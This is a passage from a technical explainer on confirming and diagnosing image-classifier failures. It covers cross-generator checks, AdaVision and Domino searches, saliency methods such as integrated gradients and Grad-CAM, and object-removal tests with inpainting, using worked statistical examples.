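If a failure depends on a quirk of one generator, it should disappear when a different one makes the images. Wiles and colleagues therefore made 30 pictures per prompt with OpenAI's text-to-image model DALL·E 2 and collected 30 photographs per description through Google Image Search. The table compares how often the ResNet-50 gave the chosen wrong label.

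| Images | Added description | Wrong label | Without it | With it | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Fly on a flower | "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL·E 2 | Crayfish in a net | "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Photographs | Fly on a flower | "bee" | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Photographs | Crayfish in a net | "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

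The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these. Suppose the flower made no difference. The nine "bee" labels would then be scattered at random over the 60 DALL·E 2 pictures, and the probability that all nine fall among the 30 with a flower would be

C(30, 9) / C(60, 9) ≈ 0.00097

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Doubling this, to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction, gives 0.002. For the two errors on photographs of flies, the same calculation gives C(30, 2) / C(60, 2) ≈ 0.25, and a two-sided p-value of 0.49. A difference this large would turn up about half the time even if the flower had no effect.

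The DALL·E 2 result for flies is therefore strong evidence that the failure isn't specific to Imagen. The photographs provide little evidence when each pair is taken alone. The two pairs together are somewhat more convincing, because all six errors occurred with the added description. If the description had no effect, the chance of that would be about 0.25 × 0.056, or 0.014, and doubling it gives a p-value of about 0.03. At the same error rate, 90 photographs of flies in each group would yield six errors with the flower and none without it, enough for a p-value of 0.03 on flies alone.

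With Stable Diffusion, the number of failures rose from 1 to 2 for flies, which is too small an increase to be meaningful, and from 4 to 16 for crayfish (p ≈ 0.002). So each of the two failures has good support from one other generator and little from another.

The test with DALL·E 2 also shows how much failure rates depend on the source of the images. The ResNet-50 recognised only 18 of the 30 plain flies from DALL·E 2, an error rate of 40%, compared with 0.48% on Imagen's plain flies. Some of the difference may come from a stricter way of counting errors in the DALL·E 2 test. Adding the flower lowered the number of correct answers only from 18 to 14, so "bee" labels increased much faster than errors overall.

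### A larger test with photographs

Wiles and colleagues also checked the 36 additional failures. For each description, they automatically downloaded the first 100 results from Google Image Search and ran five separately trained ResNet-50s on them. Six of the failures appeared in photographs, and in all six the wrong label was more frequent with the added description. The frequency of the label "hummingbird" rose from 1.1% for robins to 10.3% for flying robins, and that of "snowplow" from 5.8% for jeeps to 21.9% for jeeps parked in the snow, although some of these jeeps may have carried a plough.

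For the other 30 descriptions, none of the photographs received the wrong label, with or without the addition. Wiles and colleagues suggest there were too few images for the failures to appear. This is plausible for failures that affect around 1% of generated pictures, since even at that rate, 100 independent images have a 37% chance of containing none.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the most frequent failures didn't appear in real photographs. The ResNet-50 labelled 75% of the generated white envelopes with a red dot as "ping-pong ball", and 42% of the generated white, fluffy feather boas as "Maltese dog". Even if the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 photographs would be about 0.6%. Perhaps the search engine returned photographs that didn't fit the description, or Imagen drew these objects in a way that real ones rarely look. The error rates alone aren't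 enough to tell which, so these failures remain unconfirmed.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

An image search returns photographs that only roughly match a description. With a renderer, researchers can physically rebuild the exact scene, as Leclerc and colleagues did with scenes from 3DB. They obtained a 3D model of a studio room and gathered real objects that they had 3D models of. Some of the objects came from a published collection, and they bought and scanned the others.

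For each object, they chose five renders a ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled. They put the real object in the same place and orientation as in the render, used a phone app they had written to line up the camera, and took a photograph. The ResNet-18 was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases.

The classifier mislabelled half of the renders, so its results on renders and photographs would have agreed about 50% of the time even if they were unrelated. The 85% agreement covers both correctly labelled and mislabelled renders, so it doesn't directly give the share of failures that were real. In the worst case, all the disagreements came from mislabelled renders and 30% of those failures vanished in the photograph, so at least 70% of the failures were real.

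Agreement was better for simple, non-metallic objects, such as the bowl and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. Scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light, and tends to store reflections as if they were part of the object's colour. Leclerc and colleagues had adjusted the surfaces by hand to make them look more realistic, so agreement might be worse for unadjusted 3D models. The experiment took place in one room, so its result may not carry over to renders with other backgrounds or lighting.

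### Searching real images directly

Another way to avoid generator faults is to start with photographs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets a person search the five billion web images in LAION-5B for failures.

The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching images. The user then marks some of them as correct for the model, wrong for the model or off topic. For the next round, AdaVision mixes the embeddings of up to three images, preferably failures, into one vector qᵢ and combines this with the embedding of the text, qₜ:

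q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] qᵢ + [sin(λα) / sin α] qₜ

Here α is the angle between the two vectors, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the search looks for images like the failures, at λ = 1 it looks for images that match the text, and values in between combine the two. This steers the search toward images that are on topic and likely to cause errors. The language model GPT-3 also suggests new descriptions based on those that have already revealed many failures.

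Forty people with some training in machine learning tried AdaVision on image classifiers and other vision models for 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that searched by text alone. In one failure, ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, associated kitchen worktops with microwaves and labelled pictures "microwave" when they contained none. Because an image can have two valid labels, the rules counted naming any object in it as correct.

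Gao and colleagues compared this with Domino, which needs no human guidance. Domino groups validation images that have similar CLIP embeddings and similar classifier errors, then writes a caption for each group. They tested two versions of Domino that write captions differently. Each method produced five descriptions for each of six labels, and they retrieved 50 new images that fitted each usable description.

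| Source of the description | Failure rate of ViT-H/14 | Failure rate of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from a template | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The table leaves out the Domino captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". These made up about 62% of the captions from the template and a third of those from the captioning model. With the remaining captions, ViT-H/14 still failed more than five times as often as with the plain description. The comparison may favour AdaVision, because it comes from the paper that introduced AdaVision and the test images were collected with AdaVision's retrieval system. As a partial check, the paper also tested images collected from Google for AdaVision's descriptions. ViT-H/14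 failed on 23.3% of these, compared with 27.4% of a fresh sample from LAION-5B.

Domino can find only failures that the validation set contains. With 50 images per label and 90% accuracy, each label has about five errors to group, and they may have nothing in common. A caption can also describe a group correctly but miss the reason for the errors. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" was a sensible caption, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

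AdaVision can search far more images but needs a person to judge them. It depends on CLIP, which becomes less reliable as descriptions grow more complex, and on LAION-5B, which has few specialised images such as medical scans. Neither method can produce a scene that nobody has photographed, or show the same fly with and without a flower.

### Error clusters described by newer models

Newer vision-language models write better captions, but grouping the images remains difficult. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a method inspired by Domino on a classifier for 93 breeds of dog. They first subtracted from each image's embedding the average embedding of its breed:

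r(x) = e(x) − ē(y)

where e(x) is the embedding of image x and ē(y) is the average for its label y. What remains should describe mainly the surroundings, so that a poodle in the snow ends up near a beagle in the snow. A program then grouped these vectors, and GPT-5 mini described each group in a few words after seeing ten of its images.

The nine groups made sense to people. One contained puppies and another dogs lying on furniture. But 53% of the 887 test images belonged to no group, and the classifier made about half of its errors on these. The worst group, blurred or low-resolution pictures with cluttered backgrounds, had an accuracy of 71%, compared with 90% overall. It had only 14 images, so the classifier made about four errors where one or two would be normal. A single group of that size has about a 4% chance of an accuracy this low by luck, and the chance that the worst of nine such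 groups does this badly is higher.

The method worked better when Alblas and colleagues added strong artificial disturbances such as rain, snow and black bars. It then assigned every image to one of three groups, mostly according to the type of disturbance. It was less helpful for 289 images of military vehicles from three videos. The groups mostly matched the videos, which the researchers could have told apart without any analysis. One group had an accuracy of only 44% and consisted almost entirely of low-quality footage, but its description didn't mention the poor quality.

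Extra information about the images can help find systematic failures. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to chest X-rays, which come with written reports and technical data. They planted three kinds of fault in classifiers and measured what share of the ten highest-ranked images in the best group had the planted property. In one test, the training set contained very few side views of patients with an enlarged heart. The share was 62% when Domino used only the images and 91% when it used only the technical data, which include the view. Among all misclassified images, 30% had the property.

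Wrong training labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal X-rays, and only about half of the versions they tested did better than taking all the misclassified images. Even so, the word "portable" kept standing out in the texts that went with the errors. Portable machines usually take frontal X-rays, the ones with flipped labels, but the machines' portability had nothing to do with the fault.

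## Using saliency maps to locate the source of an error

Once people have confirmed that a picture the classifier labels "bee" shows a fly, the next step is to find the part of the picture that caused the error. A saliency map explains only one output of the classifier at a time, so the experimenter first has to choose which output to explain.

### The choice of output

Three outputs are useful for a misclassified image: the score for the wrong label, the score for the true label, and the margin between them. They answer different questions. Suppose a very simple classifier adds up contributions from three parts of the picture:

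| Part | Score for "bee" | Score for "fly" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Large eyes | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Petals | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The wings did not contribute to the error, although they have the largest number in both the "bee" and "fly" columns. Without them, both scores would fall by 5 and the answer would still be "bee". Without the petals, the scores would be 5 for "bee" and 8 for "fly", so the answer would be "fly". The petals rank first only in the margin column. That column also shows that the eyes raised the score for "fly", the right answer, more than the score for "bee", but not by enough to change the answer.

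The columns for the single labels show that the petals contribute 5 to the margin by raising the score for "bee" by 4 and lowering the score for "fly" by 1.

A map for a single score can also change when the classifier's probabilities don't. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount, even if that amount depends on the picture. Suppose a network adds 10 to all its scores whenever petals are present. The petals' contribution to "bee" rises from 4 to 14 and their contribution to "fly" from −1 to 9, but the probabilities stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that someone could use this trick to give the gradients of single scores almost any pattern. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on a real network, completely changing the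 heat map without changing the probabilities. The trick doesn't affect the margin, because the added amount cancels.

A map for the probability of "bee" is also safe from this trick. If "bee" and "fly" are the only labels with a noticeable probability, its gradient is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂m/∂xᵢ

where p is the probability of "bee", m is the margin and xᵢ is the i-th number in the picture. The map has the same pattern as the one for the margin, but it is fainter when the classifier is confident. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.88 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. If other labels also have noticeable probabilities, their gradients enter the map too, which doesn't happen with the margin.

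### Plain gradients

The simplest map consists of the margin's gradients, gᵢ = ∂m/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced such maps for ImageNet classifiers, using the score of a single label rather than a margin. The paper starts from the case where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures that pixel's importance. In a neural network, the gradients replace these weights, but only for small changes to the picture.

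To make the map, a program runs the classifier on the picture, then uses backpropagation to calculate the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three for each pixel. The map has the same resolution as the picture and needs only one backward pass, but the program usually needs the classifier's weights.

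Ignoring the gradient's sign makes sense when looking for influential pixels, because the sign only shows whether brightening a pixel helps or hurts recognition. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background makes it harder to recognise, while brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it easier, but the ball's pixels are influential in both cases.

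For the margin, the program has to subtract one score from the other before it takes absolute values. In the table above, the petals contribute 4 and −1 to the two scores, so the difference is 4 − (−1) = 5. Taking absolute values first would give 4 − 1 = 3.

Maps of plain gradients usually look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues added so little noise to a photograph that a person could not see it and the classifier still gave the right label, yet the gradients at a pixel changed considerably. They therefore proposed averaging the maps of several noisy copies:

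ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + noiseₖ)

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range from the image's darkest to its brightest value, and reports little further change beyond about 50 copies. The method needs the same access to the classifier as plain gradients, but with 50 copies it takes about 50 times the computation.

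Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. The smoothed maps looked more coherent and followed the objects more closely. This doesn't prove that they describe the classifier better, since the classifier may respond to scattered pixels.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be zero even for something that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one number:

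f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A gradient map can give no importance to an input that affects the output. Consider the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give x no importance, although changing x to 0 would change f from 1 to 0.

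A few yellow petals in a picture might be enough to push a feature that supports "bee" to its maximum, which is called saturation. Slightly changing the petals then has no effect, so the gradient map stays dark over the flower, even though removing the whole flower would change the label.

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring gradients along a path. The path begins at a baseline x′, usually a black image, and gradually fades in the real picture x. The attribution for the i-th number is

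IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂m(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. They call the result integrated gradients.

For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the point on the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 in the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance, 2 − 0, gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

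The result is an example of completeness, the general property that the attributions of all the pixels add up to m(x) − m(x′), the picture's margin minus the baseline's. Integrated gradients are also linear, so with the same baseline, the map for the margin is the map for "bee" minus the map for "fly".

A program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, and recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. The map has the same resolution as the picture, and the method needs the same access to the model as plain gradients.

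### How the baseline changes the answer

In the example, a baseline of 0.5 gives x = 2 an attribution of 0.5, because f(0.5) is already 0.5. A baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. All three attributions are valid, because each compares x = 2 with a different baseline.

The formula can produce misleading maps for images. Because it multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel the same colour as the baseline always gets zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that such a map can never highlight a black ball if the baseline is black.

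The same problem arises with a dark fly on a white daisy. With a black baseline, the fly's body gets almost no attribution, however much the classifier depends on it, while the bright petals can get a lot. Someone who already suspects that the flower caused the error would take this as confirmation. With a white baseline, the petals get almost no attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no objects and has a score near zero. Black images and random noise both qualify, and black tends to give cleaner maps. When the map is for a margin, m(x′) is also worth checking. If the classifier scores "bee" 1.5 higher than "fly" on a black image, the map for a picture with a margin of 2 accounts for only the remaining 0.5.

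It is safer to repeat the calculation with a black, a white and a blurred baseline, and to trust the result only if the same object ranks first each time. The code also needs checking, because many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before they pass a picture to the network, which makes a baseline of zeros medium grey instead of black.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from inside the network. It was designed for convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, whose layers apply small filters across the whole picture. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each feature is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these grids in four steps:

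1. Run the classifier on the picture and store the feature maps Aᵏ.
2. Backpropagate from the chosen output y to the feature maps, and average the gradient of each one over its Z cells: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

The method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and needs access to an inner layer. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, an older network, and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, where each cell is 32 pixels wide.

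Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those regions probably support other labels. When the output is the margin, the negative regions support the true label, so it is better to keep them. Subtracting two finished maps can also give the wrong margin. For example, a cell with −1 in the map for "bee" and −4 in the map for "fly" before zeroing contributes 3 to the margin, but both finished maps show zero there.

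For ResNet-50, this version of Grad-CAM has an exact interpretation. The features φₖ in the network's last layer are the averages of the feature maps over the 49 cells, so

m = (1/49) Σ_cells Σₖ [w(bee)ₖ − w(fly)ₖ] Aᵏ(cell) + b(bee) − b(fly)

Without the ReLU, the 49 numbers in the map therefore add up to the margin, apart from a constant. But each number can also depend on pixels outside its cell, because the earlier layers combine information from a wide area. For example, the number for a cell over the petals can also depend on the insect beside them.

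| Method | Smallest unit | Access needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | One pixel | Gradients for the pixels | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | One pixel | Gradients for the pixels | About 50 of each |
| Integrated gradients | One pixel | Gradients for the pixels, and a baseline | 20 to 300 of each |
| Grad-CAM | One cell of an inner layer | Values and gradients of that layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |

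All four methods need gradients, while maps made by deleting regions don't.

### What Grad-CAM revealed about some errors

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. It labelled several female doctors "nurse" and male nurses "doctor", and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The training images supported this explanation, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90%, which supported it further.

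The coarse grid was less helpful for skin lesions. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers to distinguish harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. All 30 misclassified one mole as melanoma. The Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole mole, so it did not show which feature had caused the error. In another case, a classifier labelled a melanoma as a mole with 99.6% confidence, and the map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

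Grad-CAM is therefore more useful when the suspected cue is well away from the object, like the dark corners. A fly 40 pixels wide on a flower is difficult for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, because one cell of the map can contain most of the insect and the petals around it. Integrated gradients can separate the insect from the petals more finely, but the map will be noisier.

A clear map can also make a label's score seem higher than it is. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph of a cat and a dog very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, was about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. Programs usually scale each map to its own brightest point, so the map for a label with a very low score can look as convincing as the map for the top label. To compare two labels,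 one should draw both maps on the same scale.

### Newer methods that separate two labels

In the first example, the wings ranked first for both labels. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) report in *CASE* that real maps often have the same problem. They tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks and two sets of photographs. For each photograph, they made one map for the classifier's first choice and one for its second, kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and measured the overlap. Two random selections would overlap by about 5%. A method passed if its typical overlap was clearly below 50%. Most of the methods failed, even though this limit is lenient.

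Their own method, also called CASE, removes from the gradient of a label u the part that it shares with similar labels:

g⊥ = gᵤ − (⟨gᵤ, ḡ⟩ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the labels that the classifier most often confuses with u. The term ⟨gᵤ, ḡ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵤ and ḡ, and ‖ḡ‖² is the sum of the squares of ḡ's entries. The rest of the calculation resembles Grad-CAM.

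For the numbers in the first table, with "fly" as the only similar label, the fraction is 21/35 = 0.6. This leaves 2 for the wings, −1.8 for the eyes and 4.6 for the petals. The petals now have the highest value, but the wings keep some of their influence, whereas the margin removes it completely.

CASE produced less overlap between labels than the other methods. Williamson and colleagues also blanked out the 5% of pixels that were brightest in its maps, and the classifier's confidence fell about as much as with the other methods in most settings. CASE chooses similar labels based on mistakes on validation images, which can be a problem for a rare error. Wiles and colleagues found no fly labelled "bee" among those mistakes, so the experimenter would have to add the true label by hand or use the margin instead.

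In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments of a 2022 paper. They changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction given by different gradient maps. On nine networks, following the map for the true label's score mainly raised that score. Following the map for the margin between that score and the highest score of any other label raised the true label's probability and the network's accuracy. The map for the probability had a similar effect.

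In a second experiment, Eriksson and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to classify bird species and tested it on photographs where its second choice had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second label had 28.8% of the combined probability of the top two. They then blurred each photograph except for the regions that counted in favour of the second label. This raised its share to 46.1% when the regions came from ordinary Grad-CAM, and to 75.9% when they came from the contrastive version, which is computed for the probability. The contrastive map was therefore much better at finding the parts that decided between the two species. They could not reproduce the appearance of the original paper's heat maps because that paper did not describe in enough detail how to draw them.

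### Classifiers based on attention

A vision transformer divides the picture into patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can be divided into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much information each patch takes from every other patch. A patch can take information directly from any other patch at any distance, even one in the opposite corner of the picture.

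Plain gradients and integrated gradients need no changes, since they depend only on how the output varies with the pixels. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, so Eriksson and colleagues used the output of a late attention layer and treated each patch's numbers as one cell. The map is easy to calculate, but its positions are less reliable than in a convolutional network. By that layer, the numbers stored for a patch of petals may describe the insect, because the network doesn't have to keep information about each part of the picture in the matching patch.

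Some programs plot the raw attention weights. These are the same whichever label the experimenter asks about, so they can't explain why the model chose "bee" over "fly". In a 2017 discussion of language models, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that attention is only one of several ways an input can influence the output. Eriksson and colleagues tested a variant that weights the attention by the gradient of the chosen output, which at least makes the map depend on the label.

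The choice of output also matters for models that answer in words. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked such a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. For CLIP, the margin is the score of the sentence about a bee minus the score of the sentence about a fly.

### From pixels to objects

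A map becomes easier to use when it is summarised as a statement such as "the flower added 4 to the margin". This requires a mask for each object, which lists the pixels that belong to it. A renderer can supply exact masks. For pictures from a text-to-image model, the experimenter needs a segmenter, a program that finds the outlines of objects. The attribution of an object O is then

A(O) = Σ aᵢ, over all pixels i in O

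where aᵢ is the signed attribution of pixel i, added up over the three colours. Suppose integrated gradients give these invented results for a picture with a margin of 2 and a baseline with a margin of −1:

| Object | Pixels | Sum | Average per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 2,000 | −2 | −0.001 |
| Flower | 8,000 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| Background | 40,000 | 1 | 0.000025 |

The sums add up to 3, the difference between the two margins, as completeness requires. The flower has the largest sum, while the fly has the largest average in absolute value. The sum better measures an object's total effect, and the average shows where the influence is concentrated. A large background can reach a high sum through many tiny values, so it helps to report both.

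Summing absolute values makes the area problem worse. If noise gives each background pixel an attribution with a random sign and an average magnitude of 0.0001, the signed values nearly cancel, typically summing to about 0.03. The absolute values sum to 4, the same as the flower's total.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel and hide a real effect. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the damaged spots had positive attributions and their interiors had negative ones, so the sum over a spot could be close to zero even though the network depended heavily on it. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately for each object prevents this.

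Another way to summarise a map is to count how many of its brightest pixels fall in one region. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) selects the 0.5% of pixels with the largest gradients, about 250 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and measures what share of them lies in a rectangle around a suspected cue, in this case a watermark. This share is only meaningful relative to the share of the picture that the region covers. A flower that covers 16% of the picture would contain about 16% of the selected pixels if they were scattered at random.

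Plain gradients are a poor choice for signed sums, because adding them up over the flower measures the effect of making the whole flower slightly brighter, rather than the effect of having a flower in the picture. Grad-CAM's problem is that its cells cross the outlines of small objects. One check is to shrink and enlarge the masks by a few pixels and see whether the order of the objects changes. An object's mask also leaves out its shadow and reflections, which may have contributed to the error.

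### Where, but not what

Even a reliable map shows only where the influential pixels are. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, illustrate this limit with classifiers for "big nose" and "pointy nose", two of 40 facial-feature classifiers that share one network and differ only in the last layer. In their example, the maps for both labels highlight the same area, the nose, whether they are made with plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients.

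The two classifiers nevertheless respond to the nose in opposite ways. Cohen and colleagues used a generative model to edit photographs of faces until one classifier's output fell, and then measured the effect on the other:

relative change = (change in the other classifier's output) / (change in the first classifier's output)

A relative change of 1 means that both outputs fall equally, and a negative value means that one rises as the other falls. When the edits lowered the output for "pointy nose", the average relative change for "big nose" was −0.86. When they lowered the output for "big nose", the average for "pointy nose" was −0.42. The saliency maps showed that both classifiers used the nose, but only the edited pictures showed that they responded to different shapes.

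The same limitation applies to colour. One of Google PAIR's classifiers distinguished cats from dogs by the colour of their fur. Its saliency maps highlighted the animal's face and body, as one would hope to see with a good classifier, so the faulty classifier looked trustworthy.

If a saliency map for the misclassified fly highlights the petals, the classifier may be responding to their yellow colour, their shape or the sharp edge between the flower and a blurred background. With a renderer, the experimenter can change the colour and shape one at a time and measure the margin for each change.

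*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that draws the saliency map on training images instead of on the misclassified picture. It computes a score S for how strongly a training image is linked to the prediction, then calculates the gradient of S for each pixel of that image. To reduce noise, it applies SmoothGrad with about 50 noisy copies. For the fly, such a map might highlight the petals in photographs of bees, which would suggest where the classifier picked up the cue. The method requires the training images as well as the weights, and it too shows only where the influential pixels are.

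## Removing an object from the image to test whether it caused the error

If a saliency map for the misclassified fly highlights the petals, the experimenter can remove the flower from the image and run the classifier again. This measures the flower's influence directly, but the result also depends on what fills the gap.

### The effect of one object

The ablation effect of an object O is the margin with the object minus the margin without it:

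E(O) = m(x) − m(x without O)

Suppose a picture of a fly has a margin of 2 in favour of "bee", and removing the flower lowers the margin to −3. The effect is 5, and the label changes to "fly". If removing the flower only lowers the margin to 0.5, the effect is 1.5 and the label stays "bee", even though the flower accounted for most of the margin. A negative effect means that the object supported the true label.

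The calculation needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works without access to the weights. If a system returns probabilities, the logarithm of p(bee)/p(fly) gives the margin. If it returns only a label, the experimenter can only record whether the label changes, and would miss an effect like the 1.5 above.

A careful test has five steps:

1. Mark the object's pixels with a mask and widen it slightly, because leftover pixels at the edge can reveal what was there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) widens its masks with a brush 13 pixels across.
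2. Choose a filling for the masked region.
3. Run the classifier on the edited picture and calculate the effect.
4. Repeat this with other fillings. If the effect changes sign, the test is inconclusive.
5. Do the same to a control region, a piece of background of the same size that contains no important object. Its effect shows how much the editing alone moves the margin.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) includes such a control in its test of two models that answer questions about images. The test used an inpainter called LaMa to erase the object in question from 99 photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. Erasing the object changed the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2.8 to 3.8, while erasing equally large pieces of background changed them by only 0.32 to 0.41.

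Editing itself therefore had about a tenth of the effect of removing the object. But the models had to judge whether that object was present, so it is unsurprising that removing it had a large effect. A flower may influence the choice between "bee" and "fly" much less, and an editing effect of 0.4 would then be a serious source of error.

### Grey, blur, noise or new background

A grey patch hides the object's colours and texture but leaves its outline. Blurring keeps the rough shape and colours. Random noise hides more, but adds a pattern that rarely occurs in photographs. An inpainter, a generative model, fills the gap with content that fits the surroundings.

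In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared the four on 1,000 photographs of birds. They masked the bird in each photograph, filled the gap and measured how often Inception-v3 still classified the species correctly.

| Filling | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
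| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

They summarise this by saying that blurred or greyed objects remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. The ratio is about three for blur but only 1.5 for grey. Blurring is a particularly weak way to remove something. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, a classifier still gave the true label an average probability of 0.32.

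Noise left the fewest correct answers, but it isn't necessarily the best filling, because an unnatural pattern can lower the score for the right label no matter what it covers. Grey had this effect on a photograph of a freight car, which the classifier had given a probability of 0.832 of being a "freight car". The probability fell to 0.003 when grey covered parts of the background and left the car visible, but it was 0.898 when the same parts were inpainted. Someone who used only grey would have concluded that the classifier recognised the car by its background.

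Agarwal and Nguyen also built an inpainter into three methods that make saliency maps by removing parts of an image:

- Sliding Patch moves a small grey square across the picture and records how much the probability falls at each position. With a square of 29 by 29 pixels and steps of 3 pixels, this takes 4,356 runs of the classifier.
- LIME divides the picture into about 50 patches of similar colour, removes random combinations of them 1,000 times and fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the patches that remain.
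- Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the label. Agarwal and Nguyen simplified this method before adding the inpainter.

With inpainting, the saliency maps were about as accurate as before or more accurate on three common tests, and they depended less on settings such as the size of the square.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found no advantage in filling the removed pixels with an inpainter. They trained a network to draw the masks and checked whether these located the main object in a photograph. The error rate was 36.1% when they set the removed pixels to zero, 36.2% when they used blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two inpainters. Locating the main object is a questionable test for explanations of errors, though, since a map that correctly explains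 why the fly was misclassified might highlight the flower.

Researchers still use both realistic and simple fillings. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) removes regions with Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for realistic fillings when specialists need to find an explanation plausible. But *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its main results over black, average-colour and blurred fillings.

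### When the filling changes the answer

Covering an object with a black square adds the square to the picture, and the classifier can respond to it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for the errors that arise when a classifier responds to whatever fills the removed area instead of the rest of the picture.

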